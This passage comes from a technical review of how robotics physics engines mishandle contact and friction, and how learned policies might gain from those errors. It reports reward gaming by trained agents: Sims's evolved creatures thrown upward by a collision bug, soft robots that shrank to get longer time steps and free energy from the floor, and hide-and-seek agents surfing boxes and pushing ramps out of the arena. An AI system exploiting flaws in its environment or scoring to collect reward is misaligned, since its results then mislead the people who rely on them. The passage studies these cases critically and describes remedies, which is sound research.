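A policy trained on this task in Bullet would probably learn to squeeze less, since a stuck cup can't be put down. The same error could have helped if the task had been only to lift the cup, because a jaw lodged in the cup's wall grips it very securely. Whether an overlap helps the policy therefore depends on the task as well as the engine. In the beam and USB tests there was nothing to exploit, and a researcher who saw only those failures might have concluded that Bullet was too strict about contact.

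### Penalising overlap during training

In IndustReal, Tang, Lin and colleagues instead kept the approximate engine and reduced the reward for episodes in which parts overlapped. Their robot arm had to insert round and rectangular pegs, 8 to 16 mm across, into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. They trained it in Isaac Gym with contact methods from Factory, NVIDIA's simulator for detailed mechanical parts, at 120 physics steps a second. At that rate, a peg moving at 0.1 m/s travels 0.8 mm in one step, more than the clearance.

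Tang and colleagues state that an agent can exploit inaccurate collision dynamics to increase its reward. Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, measures how far the peg has entered the material around the hole:

1. The program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It converts these points to the coordinates of the part with the hole, using the current positions of both.
3. For each point that lies inside that part, it computes the distance to the nearest surface.
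4. It returns the largest of these distances, d.

This does not depend on the contact points the engine reports, so it can also find overlap that the engine's collision detection missed.

The researchers used d in two ways. A filter discarded the episode's return (its total reward) from the policy update if d exceeded 1 mm. A weight multiplied the return by

1 − tanh(d/ε)

where ε is a chosen distance. The weight is 1 when the parts do not overlap, 0.54 when d is half of ε, and 0.24 when d equals ε. Because it multiplies the whole return, including the bonus for success, a policy that completes the insertion with deep overlap gets little credit for it.

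The study compared four conditions: no overlap measure, the filter alone, the weight alone, and both together. It tested each with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. To see whether the successes depended on overlap, it calculated success rates under several limits on the overlap d, from 0.5 mm to no limit.

| Training condition | Success, overlap below 0.5 mm | Success, any overlap allowed |
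|---|---|---|
| No overlap measure | under 40% | under 40% |
| Filter only | under 40% | under 40% |
| Weight only | under 40% | under 40% |
| Filter and weight | 84.9–87.6% | 84.9–87.6% |

The range in the last row covers all the limits tested. It is so narrow that the successes of the policy trained with both measures cannot have depended much on deep overlap.

The right-hand column of the table rules out the simple reading that the unpenalised policy succeeds by exploiting overlap between parts and the penalised one does not. A policy that had learned to insert pegs by pushing them through the wall would score high when every success counts and low when only clean ones do. The unpenalised policy scored under 40% either way, so if it was exploiting overlap, doing so did not give it a high success rate.

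The experiment does show that discouraging overlap helped the policy learn the task. Without the penalty, the policy may have collected reward for getting closer to the goal while pressing the peg into the rim, and got stuck there. That would be a modest contact exploit, because it earns the reward for approaching but not the bonus for success. Another possibility is that the episodes with deep overlap were so erratic that they misled the learning algorithm about which actions work, in which case the policy would gain nothing from overlap. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Telling them apart would require reporting how much reward the unpenalised policy earned while the parts overlapped, or rerunning it with the overlap removed.

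Neither the filter nor the weight alone lifted success above 40%. This is also puzzling, because the filter removes every episode with more than 1 mm of overlap, so it should have helped by itself if exploiting deep overlap had been the main obstacle. Tang and colleagues do not explain why the two work only in combination.

Their other experiments also suggest caution, because the training method was sensitive to many things. All four conditions included a reward based on the distance between the shapes and a curriculum that gradually made the starting positions harder. Success was 54.2% with a reward based instead on reference points along three axes, and 32.4% with a conventional curriculum. Neither change involves overlap, yet each lowered success by a similar amount. Without any of the three new techniques, the insertion policy succeeded in only about 12% of attempts, which is hard to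 reconcile with the idea that overlap offered an easy route to the bottom of the hole.

The full method transferred reasonably well to a real robot, which completed 100 of 120 insertions of pegs, gears and electrical connectors. When it failed to insert a part fully, the part had almost always wedged in its socket. These trials used policies trained with all the techniques, so they don't isolate the effect of the overlap penalty.

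### What later assembly studies kept

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 100 different two-part assemblies. Most of the computer models, which came from an earlier dataset, already overlapped slightly when assembled. With such parts, even a perfect insertion ends in an overlap that no real robot could reproduce. So the researchers moved the surface points of each inserted part until it had 0.5 mm of radial clearance.

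AutoMate also kept the overlap penalty but weakened it. It measures the overlap at every time step and reduces the reward for that step, but as the formula is written, the success bonus is added separately and the penalty doesn't reduce it. The bonus also no longer depends on the last step, because the inserted part only has to come close enough to its goal at some point during a stretch of 32 steps. A policy that reached the goal through a brief overlap would lose some reward along the way and still receive the full bonus.

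The results show no evidence that policies often succeeded by pushing parts through each other. Policies trained separately for 20 of the assemblies completed 86.5% of 200 insertions on a real robot, similar to the success rate in simulation. Real plastic parts can't pass through each other, so a policy that inserts them doesn't need overlap, even if it used overlap in training.

*AutoMate* also shows the limits of the penalty. Its version of the IndustReal method, which included the penalty, averaged 38% success in simulation across the 100 assemblies. Adding demonstrations, made by reversing recorded disassembly paths, raised this to 81.5%. The paper does not report a run without the penalty, or how many of the simulated successes involved overlap.

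Other groups have changed what the policy gets paid for. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, penalise force instead of depth. If F is the contact force on the gripper and F_th a chosen limit, the policy loses

β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

at each step, where β sets the size of the penalty. The aim was to stop real parts from slipping or breaking. Lighter pressing should also reduce overlap, but the evaluation covers only success, duration and force. On a real robot, with an 8 mm peg and 0.5 mm of clearance, the full method succeeded in 84% of 45 trials. Without the force penalty it succeeded in 64% or 71%, depending on the stiffness of the controller. With so few trials the size of the benefit is uncertain, and gentler handling could explain it without any reference to errors in the simulator.

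In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained policies in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer training framework, for parts with nominal clearances of 0.02 to 2 mm. They multiply the reward for downward progress by exp(−κ d_xy), where d_xy is the horizontal distance between the part and its target and κ sets how quickly the reward falls with that distance. A part several millimetres off centre therefore receives less reward for moving down, which reduces the incentive for the kind of result seen in *Midas*.

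This multiplication is much less useful against small overlaps. For the reward to fall by even 10% at an offset of 0.05 mm, κ would have to be about 2.1 per millimetre, which would leave the policy only about 0.003% of the reward for moving down at an offset of 5 mm. The multiplication also does not apply to the bonuses for reaching certain depths.

The smallest of these clearances, 20 micrometres, is less than the average overlap of 23 to 48 micrometres that Lee and colleagues measured in Isaac Sim. The parts and settings were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a simulated hole of that size probably doesn't constrain the part as precisely as a real one would. The policies still worked on real parts, and one that had trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were new to it. Ma and colleagues gave their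 policies the force at the fingertips as an input, and a policy that uses this force to correct its motion may not need the simulated wall to be in exactly the right place.

Bronars and colleagues went furthest in removing opportunities for overlap without adding a penalty. They trained policies in MuJoCo to find the hole using only the robot's joint sensors, with collision shapes that preserve the clearance between peg and hole. They count an insertion only if the peg's whole bottom face is seated in the hole, so a peg standing several millimetres inside the wall should fail.

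For the policy they used on a real robot, they also varied the plate's contact time constant between 2.5 and 10 ms across episodes. If this time constant governs the contact and MuJoCo's impedance is left at its default, the equation in the previous section gives an overlap of about 0.04 mm at 2.5 ms and 0.5 mm at 10 ms for a 200 g peg pressed down with 10 N. The clearance in training was 1 to 1.5 mm on each side. The overlap would be unreliable for a policy to exploit, because it varies more than tenfold between episodes and is usually smaller than the gap.

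On the real robot, this policy inserted eight differently shaped pegs in 173 of 237 trials, or 73%. It succeeded in 66% of trials with the tightest peg, which had 0.5 mm of clearance per side. Bronars and colleagues did not measure how deeply the pegs overlapped the plate during training, so it is unknown how much overlap contributed to the successes in simulation.

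## Missed collisions and push-out: agents that launch themselves or pass objects through walls

An agent inserting a peg can earn reward for as long as the peg overlaps the wall of its hole. Jumping and walking agents have instead gained from how an overlap starts and ends, because the engine detects it late and then throws the bodies apart.

### Crossing a wall between two checks

Most engines check for contacts once per time step, using the bodies' current positions. A body moving at speed v travels vΔt between checks, which is 50 mm at 10 m/s with a 5 ms step. Simulated robots can reach such speeds. The foot of a half-metre leg moves at 10 m/s when the leg swings at about three turns a second.

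Suppose a ball 10 mm across flies at this speed towards a wall 20 mm thick. The ball overlaps the wall only while the ball's centre crosses a 30 mm stretch, but it travels 50 mm between checks. If the starting distance is random, a check falls within that stretch 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the ball is in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next, so the engine never registers a contact, an error called tunnelling.

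With a ball 40 mm across, the stretch grows to 60 mm and at least one check always finds an overlap. But the engine usually pushes the ball out by the shortest route, which leads out of the far side once the ball's centre has passed the middle of the wall. The centre is already past the middle at the first overlapping check 40% of the time, and the engine then pushes the ball through the wall.

A body is less likely to pass through a floor than a wall because most simulations treat everything below the floor as solid. The body can enter the floor before the engine detects the collision, but it can't come out on the other side.

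A shorter time step reduces how far a body moves between collision checks but requires more computation. According to *Simulation Tuning*, a guide to Isaac Gym, the default settings divide each 1/60 of a second into two physics steps. A body at 10 m/s then moves 83 mm between checks, so it could pass through most household objects without the engine detecting a collision.

Continuous collision detection checks a body's path between time steps as well as its position at each step. The engine sweeps the moving shape from its old position to its new one, finds the moment of first contact, and either stops the body there or divides the step. According to *Integration parameters*, a settings page for the open-source physics engine Rapier, the engine can sweep fast bodies against fixed ones and can also subdivide the step. By default the pieces are no shorter than 1/6,000 of a second, in which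 a body at 10 m/s moves 1.7 mm. Users can switch all of this off with one setting. Continuous detection can't prevent an overlap that builds up slowly under a load, because the engine has already detected that contact and is allowing the bodies to press into each other.

### How fast an engine pushes bodies apart

For a contact without compliance, the separation speed that Bullet and ODE aim for at an overlap of depth p is simply

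v_out = β p / Δt

where β is the error reduction parameter. For a given depth, a shorter step makes the push-out faster, because the bodies have less time to cover the same distance.

The choice of β has a large effect. The table is for a 1 kg body that is at rest 10 mm inside the floor when the engine detects the overlap, with a 5 ms step and normal gravity.

| Correction | First push-out speed | Kinetic energy | Result |
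|---|---|---|---|
| Whole overlap in one step (β = 1) | 2 m/s | 2 J | The body flies about 20 cm into the air |
| One fifth per step (β = 0.2) | 0.4 m/s | 0.08 J | The body gets within 1 mm of the surface in 40 ms and doesn't leave the floor |
| Whole overlap, but no faster than 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.02 J | The body reaches the surface in 50 ms and rises about 2 mm above it |

Lifting 1 kg by 10 mm takes 0.1 J, but removing the overlap in one step adds about twenty times that much energy. The surplus grows quickly with depth p because the kinetic energy, ½m(βp/Δt)², is proportional to p². The engine adds this energy itself, without any simulated motor or muscle doing the work.

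The last row of the table lists a push-out speed limit, which PhysX calls the maximum depenetration velocity. A limit prevents violent launches, but it lets overlaps last longer. At 0.2 m/s the engine needs a quarter of a second to clear a 50 mm overlap, and an assembly policy could pass its success check while the parts still overlap. Some engines instead shift the bodies apart without changing their velocities. This prevents the launch, but a body shifted upwards still gains height without any work being done to lift it.

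An engine pushes objects apart just as hard when it calculates an overlap that isn't there. PhysX can produce these false overlaps, which a later section covers.

### When the correction adds energy

An agent usually gains no speed from a single hit on a wall. If its body was outside the wall at the previous check, it is at most vΔt deep, so the engine pushes it out at a speed of at most βv. If β is no greater than 1, the body leaves no faster than it arrived, which looks like an ordinary bounce on screen.

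The body can gain energy when the engine pushes it out in a different direction from the one it came in. For example, a foot moving horizontally at 10 m/s meets the side of a block just below the top edge. At the next check, the foot might be 40 mm inside the block horizontally but only 10 mm below the top, so the shortest way out is up. Removing the overlap in one step gives the foot an upward speed of 2 m/s and leaves its horizontal speed unchanged, whereas a real foot would have hit the side of the block and stopped.

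Energy can also come from penalty springs, a simpler contact model in which the floor pushes back with a force proportional to the depth. The engine calculates this force at the start of a step and applies it for the whole step, even if the body leaves the floor halfway through. Take a 1 kg body that lands at 1 m/s on a floor with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and no damping, and ignore gravity:

- With a 1 ms step, the body is at most 1 mm deep at the first check. The force is up to 100 N and changes the body's speed by up to 0.1 m/s. The floor slows the body and returns it over several steps, and its energy changes by less than 3%.
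- With a 5 ms step, the body can be 5 mm deep at the first check. The force is then 500 N and changes the speed by 2.5 m/s in one step, so the body leaves at 1.5 m/s with more than twice its original energy.

In the second case the result depends on timing. If the first check finds the body only 2.5 mm deep, it leaves at about 0.9 m/s and has lost energy. Averaged over all possible depths at the first check, a landing adds about 23%, while a perfectly timed one adds 125%. Training that rewards height or speed will favour the movements that produce well-timed landings, and the agent can repeat them with every step it takes.

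### Sims's jumping creatures

Lehman and colleagues report that Karl Sims's jumping creatures from 1994 gained height from a bug in the code for collision detection and response. When a creature brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Sims could measure jumping by the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached, so such a throw would directly increase its fitness.

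Real bodies can't do this, because two parts of the same body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cannot lift its centre of mass unless the body also pushes on the ground. The bug could have worked in two ways. The engine may have applied unbalanced forces, which would lift the creature even in empty space. Or the forces may have balanced but been far too strong, so that one of the two parts kicked against the floor. Other creatures in Sims's experiments reportedly moved by hitting themselves with paddle-like limbs, because of a fault in how the simulation conserved momentum. That makes unbalanced forces somewhat more likely, although the two faults may be different.

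Missed collisions are a less likely cause, because Sims's simulator partly guarded against them by shortening the time step when a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance. It used instantaneous impulses for fast collisions and penalty springs for slow ones. Corners are difficult for any such scheme because they have no single surface direction along which to push. If the code chose a poor direction or overestimated the depth of the overlap, a gentle touch could produce a large force. This mechanism is a guess, since the published account gives only the location of the bug.

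The case has good first-hand support, since Sims co-authored the collection in which it appears, but the account is only a few sentences long and gives no jump heights. After Sims repaired the bugs, the creatures evolved other, physically valid ways of moving. This strongly suggests that the jumps depended on the error, but there is no record of how the same creatures scored without it.

Such problems continued after a commercial engine replaced Sims's own physics code. Taylor and Massey rebuilt the system in 1999 and early 2000 with an engine from MathEngine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. The engine used Baumgarte's method to correct joints and contacts, usually with a time step of 50 ms, so a limb moving at only 1 m/s would travel 5 cm between collision checks.

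Some evolved creatures moved so violently that the solver failed to converge. The engine then computed wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when there were too many, or when speeds showed that a creature had already exploded. Their fitness functions rewarded movement, so an explosion might have scored well without these checks, though they do not report that any creature gained fitness this way.

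Their remedy withholds the reward without changing the physics. It catches only faults that trigger warnings or produce extreme speeds, so a creature that gained a little energy from each contact could go undetected. Taylor and Massey had similar problems with other engines, including Havok, and concluded that an evolutionary algorithm will almost inevitably run into such weaknesses.

### Soft robots that lengthened their own time step

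The soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues had control over the time step because their simulator set it according to the robot's body. A policy with a fixed body normally has no such control.

In the almost two decades since Sims's work, evolved bodies had not become obviously more complex, possibly because researchers had built them from rigid parts. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues responded by evolving soft robots made of cells of several materials.

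Lehman, Cheney and colleagues describe the exploit. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot. It assumed that robots with more cells would be less stable, so it gave them shorter time steps than robots with few cells.

Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps longer. During these steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them back up. The robots used the extra energy from this push to vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

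In the penalty-spring example, doubling the time step quadruples the largest change in speed that the first push can cause. A cell can sink twice as deep before the first check, which doubles the force, and the force then acts for twice as long. The upward push alone would only make a robot hop on the spot. To travel, the robot needs some asymmetry, such as a body that leans as it leaves the ground or grips with one side before the other. Lehman and colleagues do not describe how the robots turned the vertical push into horizontal movement.

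*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012) describes a simulator of the same kind, possibly an earlier version of the one Cheney's group used. The stiffest connection between two masses limits the simulator's time step, so an extremely stiff floor would slow down the whole simulation. To avoid this, the designers made the floor under each cell exactly as stiff as the cell itself. They acknowledged that this let cells sink significantly into the floor in some cases, but considered the overall behaviour appropriate.

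That was a sensible choice for watching a soft object settle on the ground. It is riskier when an algorithm searches through thousands of bodies for the fastest one, because nothing keeps the search within the cases the designers had in mind. If Cheney's robots ran on a floor like this, their overlap came partly from the soft floor and partly from late detection.

The researchers made three changes:

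- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removes energy during each bounce.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the bodies that had received the longest steps.
- They changed the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration.

The last change deals with the fault that Lehman and colleagues identify. The minimum size only keeps evolution away from the worst cases, so a fast robot of permitted size might still gain a little energy from the floor. Extra damping also takes energy from robots that hop legitimately.

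This is one of the clearest contact exploits on record. The robots earned fitness from the motion, and Lehman and colleagues explain how their small bodies led to the free energy. For the third test, however, they give no speeds before or after the repairs. The researchers also made several changes, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known examples from reinforcement learning come from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). Two teams of one to three agents trained against each other in MuJoCo. The agents were spheres that could push themselves around, grab objects and lock them in place. Each arena contained walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%.

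After the opening phase, each hider received a reward of 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside an 18 m square. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps.

The hiders nevertheless learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. This took about 110 million episodes and required no unusual physics.

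OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed four surprising behaviours in its report on the work. These behaviours differ in their causes and in how thoroughly the paper covers them.

| Behaviour | Cause given | Coverage in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers ride on boxes | Agents can push themselves without touching the ground | Full explanation |
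| Hiders run away endlessly with a box | No penalty for leaving the play area | Short mention |
| Hiders remove ramps from the play area | Contact physics | General remark about physics inaccuracies |
| Seekers launch themselves upwards off a ramp at a wall | None beyond the right angle of approach | General remark about physics inaccuracies |

The endless running is a gap in the reward, and the penalty for leaving the arena closes it. The other three need more explanation.

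#### Box surfing

After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to use the locked ramps for what the researchers called box surfing. A seeker dragged a box next to a ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* quotes Bowen Baker as saying the team had not expected this. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

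Baker and colleagues explain that the agents' movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is on the ground, so an agent that holds the box it is standing on moves the box too. A person standing on a crate can't push it across a room this way, because every push on the crate comes with an equal push back on the person.

Box surfing is impossible in reality, but it doesn't depend on errors in how the engine simulates contact. The force that moves the seeker comes from the rules for the agents' actions, so the seeker could still surf across the arena in an engine with perfect friction and collision detection. To prevent this, a designer would have to disable the movement force for agents that are off the ground.

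#### Ramps that leave the play area

The hiders' removal of ramps is more likely to be a contact exploit, since according to Packt Hub they abused contact physics to do it. Removing the ramps would help the hiders because without one the seekers can't climb into a shelter or get onto a box.

How the ramps got out is less clear. A hider may have rammed a ramp into a wall until the ramp's middle passed the middle of the wall, and the engine then pushed it out of the far side. With MuJoCo's default softness, a body sinks about 7 mm for each m/s of impact speed, so a ramp would have to hit a 10 cm wall at almost 7 m/s to get past the middle. That is fast for an agent dragging a ramp, so the walls may have been thinner or the contacts softer, or the ramps may have left in another way, such as over a wall.

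Baker and colleagues do not connect the behaviour to a time step, a wall thickness or a contact setting. They refer readers to videos, which can show a ramp leaving the arena but not the forces the engine computed.

The hiders also might not have lost reward without the error. They could instead lock ramps at the edge of the arena, and the seekers could not unlock them. If locking kept the seekers out just as well, the error only gave the hiders a different way to earn the same reward. The error would have helped the hiders more after the seekers learned to surf, because seekers could start surfing by climbing even a locked ramp. Neither the paper nor Packt Hub reports how often hiders removed ramps or what they gained from it.

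OpenAI released the environment code and some trained policies. If one of those policies removes ramps, other researchers could replay its episodes with a shorter time step or harder contacts and see whether the ramps stay inside.

#### Seekers that launch themselves

The seekers' launch is harder to classify, because running up a ramp also sends real bodies into the air. A seeker that turns all its speed v into height rises by v²/2g, which is 1.3 m for a run at 5 m/s. The movement action may add height, since it keeps pushing the seeker against the ramp and the wall after the seeker has left the ground. Both effects would occur even if the engine handled contact perfectly.

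Push-out alone probably can't explain a high launch in MuJoCo, because the engine's default settings separate bodies gently. By the equation in the section on soft contact, a body that starts at rest at depth p reaches a push-out speed of at most p/(eT), ignoring gravity. With the default time constant T of 20 ms, a seeker would have to start 24 cm inside a surface to rise by one metre.

A narrow gap between a ramp and a wall changes the calculation. When two fixed surfaces meet at an angle α and each pushes a body away at speed u, the body has to leave through the open side at

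u / sin(α/2)

For surfaces 10° apart, this is more than eleven times u. A fruit pip squeezed between two fingers shoots out for the same reason. In such a gap, an overlap of about 2 cm with each surface would be enough for a one-metre jump. This would fit Packt Hub's remark that the seekers had to run at the wall with a ramp at the right angle, but so would an ordinary ramp jump.

The height of the launch would help decide between these explanations. If seekers rose well above v²/2g, even after allowing for the work done by the movement force, the extra energy would have to come from contact. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Packt Hub report the launch height or the speed of the run before it.

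## How engines approximate friction, and policies that gain from it

Friction lets a robot push itself along the ground and a gripper lift a cup by squeezing it. Coulomb's law limits friction to μ times the normal force in every direction. Engines depart from this law in several ways, and researchers can calculate most of the resulting errors exactly. The evidence that trained policies gain from these errors is much weaker.

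### Grip that depends on direction

With the four-sided friction pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the engine limits two perpendicular components of the friction force separately:

|f₁| ≤ μ fₙ,  |f₂| ≤ μ fₙ

In a diagonal direction, both components can reach their limits at once, so the total friction can be √2 times the maximum that Coulomb's law permits.

The error of MuJoCo's default pyramid has the opposite sign. According to MuJoCo's documentation, every force the pyramid permits lies inside the round cone. In effect the two components share one limit:

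|f₁| + |f₂| ≤ μ fₙ

The engine Genesis builds its pyramid the same way. The table gives the largest horizontal push that a 1 kg block withstands on a level floor with μ = 0.5.

| Friction rule | Push along an axis | Diagonal push |
|---|---|---|
| Round cone | 4.9 N | 4.9 N |
| Separate limits | 4.9 N | 6.9 N |
| Shared limit (MuJoCo, Genesis) | 4.9 N | 3.5 N |

Separate limits also make a sliding body change course, because friction acts at full strength on both components of the motion and the smaller one stops first. Suppose the block slides at 1 m/s in a direction 10° from one axis. Real friction would stop it after 10 cm in a straight line. With separate limits, the sideways motion ends after 35 ms, and the block stops about 15 mm to the side of where it should. Le Lidec and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they slid a cube across a plane. A pyramid with more sides reduces the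 error but takes longer to compute.

Separate limits could help a walking robot that braces its legs outwards for balance. If a foot uses 80% of its available friction to push sideways, Coulomb's law leaves 60% for pushing forwards. Separate limits leave 100%, so the robot can brace itself without losing any forward traction. MuJoCo's shared limit leaves only 20%, and a policy trained with it would probably learn to keep its feet under its body.

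The error is well established, but there is no documented policy that gains from it. The pyramid's axes usually have a fixed direction on a flat floor, so a simple test would be to turn the robot and its task by 45° and run the same policy again. If the reward changed, that would show that the policy depends on the pyramid's direction.

### Creep where surfaces should stick

In some contact models, surfaces under a sideways load never quite stick. The friction force grows with sliding speed until it reaches Coulomb's limit, so a contact can only resist a load by slipping a little. Castro, Permenter and Han (2021), in *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact*, write this regularised friction as

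fₜ = min(‖vₜ‖ / r, μ fₙ)

where r is a small positive number. Their solver, SAP, is part of Drake. They keep r small so that the slip is very slow, and they point out that MuJoCo's version can slip noticeably.

MuJoCo's creep speed follows from the same equation as its overlap. Along the normal, a spring and a damper push the bodies apart. Along the surface there is no position error to correct, so with the round cone the spring term disappears and only the damper remains. If a is the acceleration along the surface that the load would cause without friction, s the impedance and b the damping, the sliding acceleration is

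v̇ = (1 − s) a − s b v

The body settles at the speed where this is zero:

v = (1 − s) a / (s b)

With the default settings, b is about 105 per second. If several contacts share the load equally, the speed is divided by their number.

Under Coulomb's law, a box standing on its four corners on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 1 stays still. By the equation, it creeps downhill at about 1.3 mm/s, or nearly 8 cm a minute. A 100 g object held between two fingertips with 10 N of force slips down through the grip at about 2.5 mm/s.

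A policy that tightens its grip on a slipping glass, as a person would, gains almost nothing in this model as long as the load is below Coulomb's limit. Once the overlap exceeds 1 mm, the impedance stays constant and the normal force no longer appears in the formula.

Designers can reduce the creep in several ways:

- A shorter contact time constant increases b. Going from 20 ms to 4 ms makes the creep five times slower, a much smaller improvement than for the resting overlap.
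- The option impratio makes contacts stiffer along the surface than along the normal, without raising the friction coefficient. Its default is 1, and a value of 10 slows the held object from 2.5 to 0.25 mm/s. It works best with the round cone, because each edge of MuJoCo's pyramid mixes normal force with friction.
- The NoSlip pass recalculates friction after the main solver has finished, this time with no softness along the surface.

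MuJoCo's documentation calls the NoSlip pass an ad-hoc correction because the combined calculation no longer solves a single well-defined problem. It also warns that the pass occasionally makes models with many interacting contacts unstable.

When Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing quadruped sideways, compliance along the surface made its feet oscillate instead of coming to rest. Beker and colleagues also list creep among the artifacts of the convex contact model. In one scene of their benchmark, a simulated hand replays a recorded command to lift a toy in a delicate four-fingered grasp that holds only if the friction is accurate. The scene would make a good test of creep.

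Creep normally hurts a policy that has to hold something, but it could help in a task that rewards moving an object within the hand. Suppose the 100 g object is a tool and the hand presses its tip against a table with 10 N. The two fingers can resist up to 20 N in total, so the tool should stay fixed. In MuJoCo it would slide up through the grip at about 25 mm/s. A policy could reposition the tool this way without loosening its fingers, which a real hand could not do. There is no published case of a policy doing this, and papers on in-hand manipulation would be a sensible place to look for one.

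### Sliding bodies that lift off the floor

Convex contact models make sliding bodies hover, because they leave out the de Saxcé correction. A body that slides steadily does so at a height of

gap = μ Δt ‖vₜ‖

With a time step of 5 ms, a friction coefficient of 1 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 5 mm, and friction acts across it to slow the body.

Le Lidec and colleagues pulled a 1 kg cube along a plane with a friction coefficient of 0.4, using a force that grew from 0 to 20 N in one second. The cube should reach about 6.5 m/s by the end, a speed they describe as high for robotics. At that speed, the formula gives a gap of 2.6 mm with a 1 ms step. They found that the cube's deviation from an accurate reference grew in proportion to the time step, as expected from the formula.

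For rigid contact, a shorter step therefore solves the problem. For soft contact it doesn't. Castro and colleagues show that damping adds a term:

gap = μ (Δt + τ) ‖vₜ‖

Here τ is the contact's damping divided by its stiffness, measured in seconds. Shortening the time step does not change it. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off, in which realistic damping may require accepting a large gap.

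In MuJoCo, τ is about 40 ms by default, which would give a gap of 4 cm at 1 m/s. A body is unlikely to hover that high, because the default collision margin is zero. It should instead make a series of small hops, as the floor pushes too hard while the body touches it, the body loses contact, and gravity brings it back.

#### How a sliding foot can become a jump

The same error can turn horizontal speed into vertical speed. In the rigid convex model, a sliding contact at the surface must end the step with a separation speed of μ‖vₜ‖, where the exact laws require zero. Suppose a body reaches the floor moving horizontally at speed v₀, with no vertical speed. Leaving gravity aside, the contact force that satisfies the convex condition changes its velocity to

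upward speed = μ v₀ / (1 + μ²),  horizontal speed = v₀ / (1 + μ²)

With μ = 1, a body sliding at 1 m/s leaves the floor at 0.5 m/s both horizontally and vertically, and rises 13 mm. At 3 m/s it rises about 11 cm. A real body would keep sliding and slow down gradually. Le Lidec and colleagues observed a similar bounce when they pushed a cube horizontally in the convex model, and the cube also lost energy at the wrong rate.

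MuJoCo makes this jump much smaller because its damper spreads the correction over many steps. By MuJoCo's equations, the body would leave the floor at roughly 0.1 m/s and rise about a millimetre.

A policy rewarded for height or speed could in principle use this conversion. A running robot that drags its feet as they land would get a small lift from the floor without pushing down. The energy comes from the robot's own forward motion, so the gain is smaller than from the push-out errors that threw some evolved creatures into the air. No published study reports a policy that gains height this way.

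#### Whether the gap matters

Castro and colleagues argue that robots are mostly unaffected. Grasping, walking and rolling depend on contacts that stick, which the convex model handles correctly. Sliding is usually slow, and at 0.1 m/s, with a 2 ms step and a friction coefficient of 1, the gap without damping is 0.2 mm. They also recommend choosing τ close to the time step, so that the whole gap shrinks as the step gets shorter.

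MuJoCo's documentation goes further and presents the behaviour as realistic, because an object that has sunk slightly into a soft surface should rise a little when pushed sideways. That is reasonable for soft materials, but it doesn't justify the size of the effect, which depends on the friction coefficient, the sliding speed and a damping setting that users often choose for stability.

By contrast, *CENIC* (2025), a paper on simulating contact with controlled error, cites earlier work that found the convex model inadequate for simulating quadrupeds because of this gliding. The two positions are compatible if quadrupeds slip more often than Castro and colleagues assume.

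*Irrotational Contact Fields* removes the gap while keeping the problem convex. It uses a "lagged" approximation, which takes the friction limit from the normal force of the previous step. Sliding speed then no longer affects the normal force, but the friction limit is always one step out of date. This delay should matter most when a foot has just landed.

### How much friction two surfaces get

Even if the friction cone is perfectly round, its size can be wrong. ODE has an option that ignores the normal force and treats the parameter mu as a fixed friction limit in newtons, which takes little computation. If mu is 1, a 10 kg block that presses on the floor with 98 N gets at most 1 N of friction, so it slides as if on ice. A 10 g part can also get up to 1 N, about ten times its own weight, however lightly something touches it.

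In a question titled *Friction parameters (mu1 and mu2) in gazebo-reference tag*, a user of the robot simulator Gazebo, which can run on ODE, describes an object that kept slipping out of a gripper. The user raised both friction values to about 10, then noticed that ODE's manual explains the parameter as a coefficient in one section and as a force in another. A coefficient of 10 is far higher than that of almost any pair of dry materials, while a force of 10 would let each fingertip carry a 1 kg object however lightly it pressed.

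A policy trained under the second reading could learn to lift objects by brushing against them. This would be easy to detect because the friction force at the fingertips would exceed μ times the normal force. No published grasping result has been traced to this option.

PhysX can give too much friction for a different reason. It groups neighbouring contact points into a patch and applies friction at no more than two anchor points. In the original version of this method, the friction at each anchor can be based on the normal force of the whole patch, so a patch with two anchors can get about twice the correct friction. The 1 kg block from the earlier example would withstand 9.8 N instead of 4.9 N. A newer setting removes the excess by dividing the normal force between the anchors, so the same friction coefficient may give twice the grip in one version of PhysX as in another.

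A real fingertip flattens against an object and resists its twisting, which a single point contact can't do. MuJoCo therefore offers torsional friction, with a coefficient measured in metres. With a coefficient of 5 mm, a finger pressing with 10 N can resist a torque of 0.05 N·m, just enough to stop a 100 g rod from turning when held 5 cm from its centre of mass. MuJoCo's contacts leave out torsional friction by default, and a policy trained without it may learn to grasp every object near its centre.

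#### Combining two coefficients

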